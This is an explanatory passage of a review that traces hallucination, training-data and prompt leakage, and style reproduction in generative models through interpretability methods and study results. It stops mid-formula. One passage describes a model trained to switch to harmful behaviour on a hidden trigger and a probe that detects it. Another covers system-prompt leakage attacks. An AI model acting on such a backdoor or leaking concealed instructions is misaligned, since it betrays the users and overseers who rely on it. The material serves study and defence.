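# Tracing the causes of hallucination, training-data leakage and style reproduction in generative models

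## The three failures and what can count as their cause

A generative model is a program that produces new text or images after training on a very large collection of existing ones. The assistants ChatGPT and Claude run on text models, while Stable Diffusion is an image model. Such models repeatedly fail in three ways: they state falsehoods fluently, reveal text that should have stayed private, and produce pictures in the manner of particular artists. To find out why a failure happened, an investigator has to identify what kind of failure it is and then decide what kind of cause to look for. A single bad output usually has several causes at once. They can lie in a document written years ago, in how the developer scored the model during training, in the finished network, or in how the network processed one particular question.

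### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around it picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer.

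The model first converts each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. This vector is the beginning of a running internal state, which researchers call the residual stream, and there is one such state for each token position. A stack of layers then adds to it. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024),

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

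where $h_i^l$ is the state for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what the layer's attention part adds and $f_i^l$ is what its feed-forward part adds. A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution, but only by adding its opposite. So the final state, from which the model computes its probabilities, is the starting vector plus everything that every component contributed. That is convenient for diagnosis, since an investigator can take the sum apart and see which components pushed a given word up. (A rescaling step between layers makes the sum approximate.)

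Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head computes a weight for every earlier token and brings in a weighted mix of what those positions hold. After "The capital of France is", a head can carry information about France to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. It multiplies the state by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original size. The numbers in the middle are the neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes attention as mostly routing information and feed-forward layers as often retrieving facts. It also reports that one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers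 therefore prefer to work with features, which are directions in the space of activations that each stand for one recognisable property.

A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and they are the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes for one input, and they change with every word of the prompt. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples.

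### How a text-to-image model produces a picture

A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise added to its training images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each sampling step.

*What the DAAM* (2022) describes the three parts of Stable Diffusion. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. A denoiser, which predicts noise, cleans up a compressed version of the image step by step. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and restores images, expands the result into a full picture. Working on compressed images saves a great deal of computing, which was the main point of *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). That paper also introduced the cross-attention layers that feed the prompt's vectors into the denoiser.

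Cross-attention is the attention described above with its inputs split between two sources. The image state supplies the queries $Q$, the encoded prompt supplies the keys $K$ and values $V$, and the layer computes

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ sets the scale. In effect each region of the unfinished picture takes in a weighted mix of the prompt's words. *Finding NeMo* (2024), a study of memorization in these models, adds a detail that matters later: in most text-to-image models the denoiser receives guidance from the prompt only through these layers. Whatever an artist's name does to a picture, it has to pass through there.

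### The failures

A model hallucinates when it produces a fluent statement that is false or that its sources do not support. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) uses a similar definition. A model that gives the wrong date for Joe Biden's inauguration hallucinates, and so does one that summarises a report and inserts a figure the report does not contain. Surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) treat the first as a failure of factuality and the second as a failure of faithfulness. The distinction matters in practice because an investigator checks factuality against the world and faithfulness against the prompt.

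Training-data leakage occurs when a model reproduces text from its training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), researchers got a language model to output one person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number, all accurate. Such leaks result from memorization, in which a model stores a specific training example in a form it can reproduce closely. Memorization is a property of the model's weights and can exist without ever causing a leak. Both memorization and leakage have formal measures.

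A model can also leak its prompt. Developers usually put hidden instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's message. Suppose a shop's assistant has the instruction "Never offer more than 15 per cent off" and repeats that line to a customer. The line came from the model's context, not from its training data. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) also counts paraphrases as leaks, and some leaks contain no repeated text. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word and told them to hide it. The word still influenced the models' stories enough for a second model to match word to story more often than chance.

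In style reproduction, a model imitates the style of a named artist. For example, a user asks for a harbour at dusk "in the style of" a living illustrator, and the model produces a picture with her palette and line work, although she never drew that harbour. It is difficult to measure whether such a picture imitates her style or copies a particular work.

The output alone often does not show which failure has occurred. If an answer contains a phone number, the model may have memorized it in training, copied it from a document in the prompt, or made it up. Each case needs a different fix, so the first step is to identify the failure.

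### Four levels of cause

Suppose the model that gave the wrong date was trained on text that reports Biden's inauguration mostly in one kind of news sentence, "Joe Biden took the oath on 20 January 2021", and mentions Barack Obama's inauguration far more often and in many more wordings. These details are invented but realistic. The model completes the news sentence correctly, but when asked directly when Biden was inaugurated, it gives Obama's date. Why does it get the question wrong when it can complete the sentence?

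One true answer is that the training data had too little about this date in varied wording and a great deal about a rival. The model would have answered correctly if the data had included more varied documents about the date.

Another possible cause is the training objective, the score that training tries to improve. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of fact-checking, attributes hallucination partly to this score because it rewards predicting the next word and has no separate mechanism for telling truth from falsehood. A wrong year in an otherwise well-formed date counts as only one badly predicted token among billions.

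The weights store the date in a form that the model can retrieve when given the news sentence but not when asked the question. They also store a stronger association between "inauguration" and Obama's date. The date is an encoded fact, meaning that the model can reproduce it in a context like the one it was trained on.

The computation on this input can also count as a cause. Attention carried much information about "inauguration" to the last position but little about "Biden", and later layers made the wrong date more likely. The same weights could have produced the right date if the question had been worded differently.

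These answers are compatible. Training data and objective together produce the weights, and weights and prompt together produce the computation, so a cause early in the chain acts only through the later ones. Each answer implies a different counterfactual, in which the documents, the objective, the weights or the prompt had been different. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), the source of the inauguration example, gives two explanations for such an error, that the fact was scarce in the training data *or* that the model failed to retrieve it although it was there. The "or" is a little misleading, because in the case just described both hold, and the scarcity of varied wordings is a good part of why retrieval failed.

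The training objective barely penalizes false dates, but it rewards a model for reproducing a memorized phone number. It favors exact prediction of the next token, so a model that repeats a page word for word scores very well.

Biologists have long made a similar separation. Niko Tinbergen proposed in 1963 that "why does the animal do this?" is four questions, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) presents a version for machines, in which the internal mechanism is only one of the four. Tinbergen's questions do not exactly match the levels here, but here too, two people can give different explanations of one behaviour and both be right.

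Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) formalize part of this in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. For a single output, they distinguish scores for each piece of the input, each training example and each component of the network. They show that methods for all three rely on the same few techniques, such as removing something and measuring the change. All three kinds of score take the objective as given, so they can't be used to attribute a failure to it. Testing the objective's effect requires training a second model under a different one.

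### The basic tools

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as "this answer is false", from a model's activations. The investigator collects activations from examples with known labels, trains the classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. High accuracy means the activations contain information about the property.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that encodes an activation vector $h$ as a few active features $z$ out of many thousands, then reconstructs the vector from them. Training minimises $\|h - D(z)\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, where $D$ is the decoder. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity to keep few features active. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most, so the name is a guess until someone tests it.

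Activation patching takes three runs. The investigator runs the model on one prompt and stores the activations, runs it on an altered prompt that gives a different output, and then repeats the altered run with one component's activation replaced by the stored one. If the output moves back towards the original, the component carried information that made the outputs differ.

Ablation switches a component off, typically by setting its activation to zero or to its average value. The investigator then records what the model can no longer do.

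In retraining without an example, the developer removes one document from the training data, trains the model again from the start and compares the two models' outputs. Zhang and colleagues note that this takes too much compute to be practical, because every document needs its own training run. Influence functions approximate the result without retraining. If the corpus holds two copies of a page, removing only one may change almost nothing, so neither copy appears to be a cause.

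### Why a correlation needs an intervention

A probe can be right nearly every time even if later layers never use the information it found. The probe may also have learned a different property that correlates with the labels. For example, if a model's false answers are mostly about obscure people, a probe trained to detect falsehood could be detecting rare names instead.

Barez and colleagues describe researchers who trained a model to switch to harmful behaviour in response to a hidden trigger. The researchers then built a detector from the difference in activations between "yes" and "no" answers to a question such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. It separated triggered from ordinary inputs with a score above 99 per cent, where 50 is chance and 100 perfect. The researchers' explanation was that the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many directions would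 have separated them. The detector is therefore good at flagging triggered inputs, but we can learn very little from its accuracy about how the trigger works.

The remedy is to change the suspected cause and see whether the effect changes. For a probe with direction $w$, the method of amnesic probing subtracts from the activation $h$ the part that lies along $w$,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

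and lets the rest of the computation run on. If the behaviour degrades, the removed information probably mattered, though the subtraction can damage neighbouring information too. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend comparing any ablation with the ablation of random components of the same size. If the behaviour does not change, the test is inconclusive, because networks often hold the same information in several places.

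Investigators use two standards here. A component is necessary if removing it disrupts the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour persists when everything outside the component runs on substitute values. Small sets of components rarely meet both standards, and Barez and colleagues estimate that such a set typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour. Even a clean patching result rests on assumptions that researchers often leave unstated. *Position* (2026), an audit of causal claims in this research, lists three: that the chosen components cover all the causal pathways, that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel route, and that the number measured reflects the property of interest.

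The same caution applies to training data. OLMoTrace, a tool that searches trillions of tokens of training text, can find parts of a model's paragraph on the singer Celine Dion, such as "performing at a young age and gained", word for word in the corpus. The match proves that the phrase was in the corpus, but not that the model needed any particular page to write it, since a stock phrase like that probably occurs on many pages. Only removing those pages, or a trustworthy estimate of what removing them would do, would provide evidence that the model needed them.

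### What each kind of access allows

Most people who meet a failure cannot run most of these tests. What they can find out depends on what the developer has released.

| Access | What an investigator can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Check answers against references; reword the question; compare the answers of two models; search outputs for known text | Where in the network the failure arises; which training data lie behind it |
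| Open weights | All of the above, plus probes, sparse autoencoders, activation patching and ablation | Which training examples put the behaviour there |
| Training checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) | Find when a behaviour appeared; compare the model before and after fine-tuning | Which documents in that stretch of training were responsible |
| Training corpus | Search for a passage and count its copies; with the weights as well, estimate the influence of examples; with a large computing budget, retrain without them | From a search alone, whether the model made use of the passage |

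The first row describes the position of almost anyone outside the company that runs a closed commercial model. By asking repeated questions, they can show that a model gives a fact in response to one wording but not another, or that it leaks a phone number. But outputs can only confirm that a model is able to do something, not that it is unable to. A phone number may still be in the weights even if a thousand prompts fail to produce it.

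Open weights have become easier to work with because research groups have published trained sparse autoencoders for some open models, including Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma 2 and Llama Scope for Meta's Llama 3.1. Features are hard to compare across checkpoints because fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a feature, and current methods cannot reliably tell a rotated old feature from a new one. Barez and colleagues therefore advise treating any feature that seems to appear in fine-tuning as a hypothesis.

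## Separating a fact the model never stored from one it fails to recall

When a model gives a false answer, it may never have stored the right one in its weights, or it may have stored it and failed to recall it. The developer needs more training data or a larger model to fix a missing fact, whereas fine-tuning or changing how the model works towards its answer is more likely to fix a failure of recall. An accuracy score counts both as the same error, but an investigator can often tell them apart from outputs alone by asking for the same fact in several ways.

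### Knowledge profiling

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, turned this idea into a procedure called knowledge profiling. It starts from a passage that the model has probably seen in training, usually on Wikipedia. Suppose the passage includes the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. The band is the subject because it comes first in the text, and the club is the object. A direct question asks for the object ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?"), and a reverse question asks for the subject ("Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?").

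The investigator puts each question to the model eight times, with random sampling on so that the answers can differ. A second model marks every answer against the reference. The grade of a question $q$ is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

where $c_q$ counts the correct answers and $i_q$ the incorrect ones. Partly correct answers and refusals count in neither. The model passes a question if $g(q) > 0.5$.

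The model counts as encoding the fact if it passes either of two tasks. In the first, it continues the source text from the point just before the object. In the second, it reads the same text and then answers a direct question. The second task is needed because a model fine-tuned as an assistant may continue the passage in some other sensible way. The investigator turns off thinking, the intermediate text that many models write before answering, because the model might otherwise work out the answer from other facts.

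Four more questions, asked without the passage, test whether the model knows the fact. The investigator asks the direct question and the reverse question, each in wording close to the source and again in everyday wording. Here the model has to pass all four. The investigator runs them first with thinking off, then with thinking on.

These invented grades show how the Oasis fact might come out with thinking off:

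| Task | Correct | Incorrect | $g(q)$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | 7 | 1 | 0.88 | Pass |
| Passage followed by a question | 6 | 1 | 0.86 | Pass |
| Direct question, source wording | 7 | 1 | 0.88 | Pass |
| Direct question, everyday wording | 6 | 2 | 0.75 | Pass |
| Reverse question, source wording | 2 | 6 | 0.25 | Fail |
| Reverse question, everyday wording | 3 | 5 | 0.38 | Fail |

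The model encodes the fact but does not pass all four questions without thinking. If it had, the profile would be "direct recall". If thinking raises both reverse grades above 0.5 and the direct grades stay above 0.5, the profile is "recall with thinking". If either reverse grade stays at or below 0.5, the profile is "recall failure".

The remaining two profiles cover facts for which the model fails both passage tasks. If it also fails the four questions, with and without thinking, the profile is "encoding failure". If it passes them only with thinking, the profile is "inference without encoding". In that case, the model may have deduced or guessed the answer, or the passage tasks may have missed a fact it had stored.

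### What 13 models encode and recall

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark, WikiProfile, of 2,150 Wikipedia facts with ten questions each: the six above and multiple-choice versions of the last four. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, and the researchers dropped a fact if a search-assisted check found any of its questions ambiguous. They then profiled 13 models from about 4.5 million answers. Four of the models show the range, in percentages of all facts:

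| Model | Encoded | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

The two large commercial models encode 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, yet without thinking they fail to recall 26 to 34 per cent. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts they could not recall directly. About three quarters of the facts that GPT-5 still missed with thinking on were recall failures. Among the open Gemma models, the largest has far fewer encoding failures than the smallest but more recall failures, because it has more stored facts that it can fail to recall.

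### How much a pass on the encoding test proves

Calderon and colleagues chose facts because models were likely to have stored them. The figure of 95 to 98 per cent therefore can't be carried over to facts such as the history of a small company or the details of a local court case, which a model may well not have stored. An investigator who gets a false answer about such a fact has to run the test on that fact.

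A bigger worry is that a model could pass by guessing from the passage. The passage runs to about 100 words, and a text about a Manchester band in the early 1990s already narrows the choice of clubs. The researchers removed completions that looked guessable, and the smallest Gemma model passes on only 14 per cent of the facts when given the same passages, so the passages do not simply give the answers away. But a larger model is also better at guessing. One way to estimate the guessing rate would be to write similar passages about events after the model's training ended and count how many it completes correctly.

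The second definition is also much stricter than the first. A model must pass one of two tasks to encode a fact, and four of four to know it. If it passed every task independently with probability 0.9, it would encode 99 per cent of the facts and know only 66 per cent, even with no real difference between storage and recall. Tasks about one fact are not independent, so this exaggerates the effect, but the headline gap should not be read as a measure of lost access alone. The direct questions give a fairer comparison, since they ask for the same object as the passage tasks. GPT-5 passed both wordings of the direct question for 82.9 per cent of the facts it encoded, so removing the passage was enough to make it fail at least one wording for about one encoded fact in six.

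A failed encoding test is weaker evidence than a passed one, because the model may have learned the fact from a different document, and the Wikipedia passage may not prompt the model to recall it.

### The reversal curse

In 2024 Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer when asked who or what B is. The Oasis grades above follow this pattern. In WikiProfile, 12 of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions, and GPT-5 scored 82.9 per cent on direct questions and 74 per cent on reverse ones. Rewording a question without changing its direction made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons.

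When given four options to choose from, the models no longer did worse on the reverse questions. Nine did better on them than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. That goes a little too far, because a model can answer a multiple-choice question without a stored link from the club to the band. Once "Oasis" is among the options, it can check "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" in the direction in which it learned the fact. The result does show that the fact isn't missing, which is what an investigator needs to establish here. Before concluding that a model lacks a fact, an investigator should ask about it in both directions.

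Thinking reduces the gap for GPT-5 from 9 points to 2. It may let the model recall candidate bands and check each one in the forward direction, but the experiment did not test this.

### How reasoning helps recall

Surprisingly, thinking helps a model recall facts even when the question needs no deduction, such as where a band first played. Gekhman and Herzig (2026), in *Thinking to recall*, report two mechanisms. To find the first, they replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length. The model recalled substantially more answers than with reasoning off. The phrase contains no information about the question, so the gain probably comes from the extra computation the model performs for each additional token. Longer filler brought diminishing returns and never matched real reasoning.

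The second mechanism is priming by related facts. Gekhman and Herzig extracted the facts the model had written while reasoning and deleted any mention of the answer. A short list of those facts recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, and it helped even when they put it in the prompt with reasoning turned off. For example, the model failed to name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning but succeeded after listing the first nine.

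The primed facts can be false. Across hundreds of thousands of reasoning traces, those with even one false intermediate fact led to a correct answer significantly less often. Part of this gap could arise because hard questions cause errors in both the intermediate facts and the final answer. But when the researchers generated several traces for the same question and kept only those whose facts were correct, accuracy rose considerably, which difficulty alone would not explain. If a wrong answer comes with visible reasoning, each fact in that reasoning is therefore worth checking.

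Thinking might also help only by making answers more varied, so that one happens to be right. Calderon and colleagues tested this by counting how many of the eight answers were correct. In most of the models trained to think, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, thinking made correct answers more consistent, which added variety can't do. In the larger Gemma models, which the researchers only prompted to reason step by step, thinking made it more common to get at least one correct answer but less common to get the answer right reliably. A single correct answer with thinking on is therefore poor evidence that the model recalled the fact.

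Recovery also depended on whether the model had encoded the fact. Thinking recovered at most 20 per cent of the facts that had failed the encoding test, and a later summary of the work, *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), puts the range at 5 to 15 per cent. This fits the view that thinking mostly helps a model recall facts it has stored. It isn't conclusive, because a model that lacks one fact about a subject probably also lacks the related facts it could have used to infer it.

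### Supplying the first token

A hint shorter than a whole passage can also bring out an answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) wrote the first token of the correct answer into the model's response and let the model continue. They call this first-token cueing and compare it to giving someone the first sound of a word they can't recall. They tested it on 16 open models, counting only questions whose answer has at least two tokens, so that the hint was never the whole answer. The cue corrected 22 to 49 per cent of the errors, depending on the model.

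That figure overstates how much the models had stored, because the hint itself gives information about the answer. A person who has no idea which city hosted the 1900 Olympics can still guess Paris if told that the name starts with "P". A random token in the same place lowered accuracy by 22.7 points on average, but this shows only that the hint has to be relevant.

The better control pairs questions that have the same type of answer, such as a city. In one run, the model receives a question with the first token of its correct answer. In another, it receives the same question with the first token of the partner question's answer, which cannot begin a correct answer. The control matches the two tokens on the probability the model gave them beforehand, and uses only questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's likely candidates. If the hint only supplied information,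 the model should continue from either token with equal confidence.

All four models tested continued the correct start more confidently than a wrong one in 60 to 67 per cent of the questions, where chance is 50. So they held some information about the answer beyond what the hint supplied. But the margin is modest, and the wrong token changed the model's answer about as often as the right one did. An investigator who corrects an error with a hint should also try a wrong hint of the same kind before calling the error a recall failure.

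Sok and colleagues also report that sampled reasoning corrected many of the same errors without the cue. In Llama 3.1 8B, at least one of 16 attempts was right for 77 per cent of the errors that the cue had corrected, against 59 per cent of all the model's errors. They treat one correct attempt as enough to show that the model encoded the fact, and credit this criterion to Calderon and colleagues. But Calderon and colleagues' test excludes reasoning and requires a majority of correct answers. Accepting one correct answer in 16 is a much looser standard and lets in more lucky guesses.

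A model's failure to produce a fact in repeated sampling doesn't prove that it never stored the fact, either. In *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of hidden knowledge, Gekhman and colleagues measured how often a model scores a correct answer above an incorrect one. Such scores can come from probes on the model's internal states. According to Sok and colleagues' summary of the study, some correct answers ranked first but never appeared in extensive sampling. Calderon and colleagues suspect that the model would write some of these hidden answers if given the right context.

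### Facts a model can recall but does not use

Some false answers come from neither a missing fact nor a failure to recall one. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built a test called Scientist QA from 2,925 pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes a career that broadly fits both people and adds one fact that rules one of them out. For example, one description fits both Albert Einstein and the mathematical physicist Edward Witten but adds that the scientist never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, so the answer is Witten. In separate conversations, the researchers asked whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did.

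Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low thinking setting, chose the wrong scientist 699 times. In 424 of those cases (60.66 per cent), it had answered both separate questions correctly. Across the other models and settings, the share ranged from 36 to 80 per cent. Gemini, which made fewer than 100 errors on each setting, had the highest shares.

These shares are probably too high, because the separate questions are yes-or-no and a model can guess the answers. Sonnet got both right in 424 of its errors, one right in 266 and neither in 9. If it guessed with even odds whenever it lacked a fact, these counts imply that it had both facts in about 170 errors, roughly a quarter. The estimate would change if it tended to answer "no" when unsure. A stricter test would ask open questions, such as which prizes Witten has received.

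When the researchers put both scientists' profiles into the prompt, Sonnet's errors fell from 699 to 5. It could compare two careers well enough when given the facts, but failed when it had to retrieve them during the comparison. More thinking also cut its errors, to 182. Hu and colleagues explain such failures by associations that were frequent in training and override the decisive fact, but they did not measure those frequencies. In their own data, Sonnet erred less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, which contradicts the simplest version of their idea, that models pick the more famous person.

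When a model gets a complicated question wrong, it helps to ask it separately for each fact the question needs. If it gets them all right, neither more training data on those facts nor a better way of recalling them one at a time is likely to fix the error.

### What disagreement between answers shows

All the tests so far need the correct answer. Often an investigator doesn't have it and wants to know which answers to distrust. In 2024 Farquhar and colleagues proposed semantic entropy for this purpose, in the journal *Nature*. The investigator samples several answers to one question and groups those that mean the same, so that "Oasis" and "the band Oasis" count as one answer. In the simplest version, $p_k$ is the share of samples in group $k$, and the entropy is

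$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Suppose the eight answers to the reverse question about the Boardwalk were "The Smiths" four times, "Oasis" twice and "The Stone Roses" twice. The shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the entropy is 1.5 bits. Eight identical answers would give zero. This measure groups answers by meaning, whereas ordinary entropy over word sequences also rises when a model phrases one answer in several ways.

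High semantic entropy shows that the model's answers to a question vary in meaning, so any single answer is unreliable. It does not show the cause, because a model can give inconsistent answers either when it never stored the fact or when it encodes the fact but fails to recall it, as in the Oasis example.

Low entropy shows only that the model is consistent. If all eight answers were "The Smiths", the entropy would be zero, but the answer would still be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, not errors a model has learned and repeats. It would miss the model that always gives Obama's inauguration date when asked for Biden's.

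Scientist QA contains many confident errors of this kind. Hu and colleagues measured how well semantic entropy separated Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers from its right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.528 on all the questions and 0.518 on those for which the model had the separate facts. A checker that compared the answers with both scientists' full profiles scored 0.987. The checker had an advantage because it could see the evidence, but an investigator needs outside evidence to detect an error that a model repeats confidently.

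## Following a false answer through the network

Asking a model for the same fact in several ways can show that it has stored the fact and fails to produce it, but not where in the network it fails. With open weights, an investigator can look for the step where the false answer arises. The early layers may supply too little information about the subject of the question, or later attention heads may select the wrong attribute of that subject. It may also be that the model has no answer stored and produces one anyway.

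### Causal tracing

In 2022 Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that shows which activations carry a fact to the output. Suppose the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the correct next word is "Paris". The method runs the model three times, and the probabilities given here for each run are invented for illustration.

In the clean run, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80, and the investigator stores every activation. In the corrupted run, the investigator adds random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower", so that the model can hardly tell what the sentence is about, and the probability drops to 0.05. In the restored run, the noise stays but the investigator sets one activation back to its clean value. The indirect effect of that activation is the probability it brings back:

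$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Paris}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Paris})$$

| Restored activation | Probability of "Paris" | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward output, layer 12, last token of "Eiffel Tower" | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Feed-forward output, layer 12, the word "city" | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention output, layer 30, last token of the prompt | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The investigator repeats this for every layer and token and averages the effects over many prompts. The effects don't have to add up to the 0.75 that the noise removed, because information restored in an early layer also flows through later ones.

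Meng and colleagues found large effects in the feed-forward layers around the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject, and in later attention layers, at the last token of the prompt. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that tracing did not predict which layer was best to edit, so a large effect in the middle layers on one prompt is not enough reason for a developer to correct the fact by editing the weights there.

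### Too little about the subject, or the wrong attribute

The Eiffel Tower example traces a correct answer. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to false answers in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*. They start from earlier findings that a model recalls a fact in two steps. Feed-forward layers first add stored information about the subject, such as Paris, iron and Gustave Eiffel. Attention heads in later layers then select the attribute needed to answer the prompt and carry it to the last position.

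To see which step failed, they used the logit lens. This technique takes the output of an intermediate component and scores it with the matrix that normally turns the final state into token probabilities. The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary, as if the model had to answer from that component alone. Yu and colleagues looked at the feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token. If the correct answer never reached the top 1 per cent of the vocabulary in any layer, they counted an early-site failure. If it did and the model still answered falsely, they counted a late-site failure. They sorted the errors of three models on simple fill-in questions in this way:

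| Model | Questions answered correctly | Early-site share of errors | Late-site share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

Early-site failures tended to involve obscure subjects, and the false answers were often nonsensical. In late-site failures, the subject was often more strongly associated with the false answer than with the true one.

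The shares depend heavily on the cut-off. If every layer ranked tokens at random and independently, the correct answer would reach the top 1 per cent in at least one of GPT-J's 28 layers about a quarter of the time. The measured share is only 32.7 per cent. Real layers are not independent, which lowers the chance rate, but a city's name can also rank high just because the subject is related to cities. The difference between GPT-J and the newer models may come partly from how each model's intermediate outputs line up with its vocabulary. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has less general knowledge, but it answered slightly more of its questions correctly than Pythia did.

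They also tested the two sites by intervention. Here they measured how strongly the model favours the false answer $o'$ over the true one $o$:

$$y = \log \frac{p(o')}{p(o)}$$

They added noise to the subject until the model moved towards the true answer, then exchanged single activations between the false run and the noised run to see which ones changed $y$. Feed-forward outputs in the lower layers mattered most for early-site failures, and attention outputs in the upper layers mattered for late-site ones. This supports the division between early-site and late-site failures, but the model may not have recalled the fact in the noised run, because noise can lower the false answer's probability without raising the true one's. The paper's criterion also accepts any run with $y$ below 1, in which the false answer could still be up to 2.7 times as probable as the true one.

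An early-site failure can occur even when the model has stored the fact, because the prompt's wording may not trigger recall. An investigator can check this by placing the source passage before the question and repeating the logit-lens test.

### Features for known and unknown names

When a model invents an answer, an investigator has to explain both why it lacked the fact and why it answered instead of declining. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) studied why Google's Gemma 2 models answer or decline. They asked the model for several attributes of each entity, which was a basketball player, film, city or song. They called the entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest.

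They then used a sparse autoencoder to find the features active at the last token of each name. For each feature $j$ they computed

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

where $f_j$ is the share of names on which the feature is active. A feature active on 90 per cent of known names and 5 per cent of unknown ones would score 0.85. They kept the feature whose worst score across the four types of entity was highest, which rules out a feature that responds only to famous athletes. With the subtraction reversed, the same procedure gave a feature for unknown entities. In the 2-billion-parameter model, scores peaked around layer 9. The unknown-entity feature responded to "Michael Joordan", with the extra letter, and to the altered film title "20 Angry Men".

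To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues steered the model, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction $d$ to its activations:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

The researchers asked the model 100 questions about unknown entities of each type. Raising the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost all of them, far more than raising random features did. It also made the model decline to give LeBron James's birthplace. When the researchers altered the weights so that no component could write in that feature's direction, refusals fell sharply. Raising the known-entity feature made the model invent a date of birth for a fictional player called Wilson Brown instead of declining to answer.

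The evidence is stronger for refusals than for invented answers, because raising the known-entity feature lowered refusal rates only slightly. The steering vectors were also about twice as large as the activation vectors they were added to. Effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, but followed the same pattern.

The unknown-entity feature also reduced attention to the name in later heads, which carry attributes to the last position. A misspelt name could therefore cause a late-site failure for a fact the model has stored.

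Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders trained on the base model, which Google had not fine-tuned for conversation, yet the features still steered the conversational version. Fine-tuning probably connected refusals to a distinction the base model already made.

### How an attribution graph is built

Steering shows that a feature affects the output, but not the intermediate steps by which it does so. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, developed attribution graphs to map those steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how to build one.

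The first step is to train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the feed-forward layers using a small number of active features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. Replacing the feed-forward layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model, whose features are easier to interpret than neurons.

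For a single prompt, the researchers then add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, so that the output matches the original model's exactly. They also fix the attention weights at the values they had in the original run. With these fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the direct paths from $s$ to $t$, then the arrow between them has the strength

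$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

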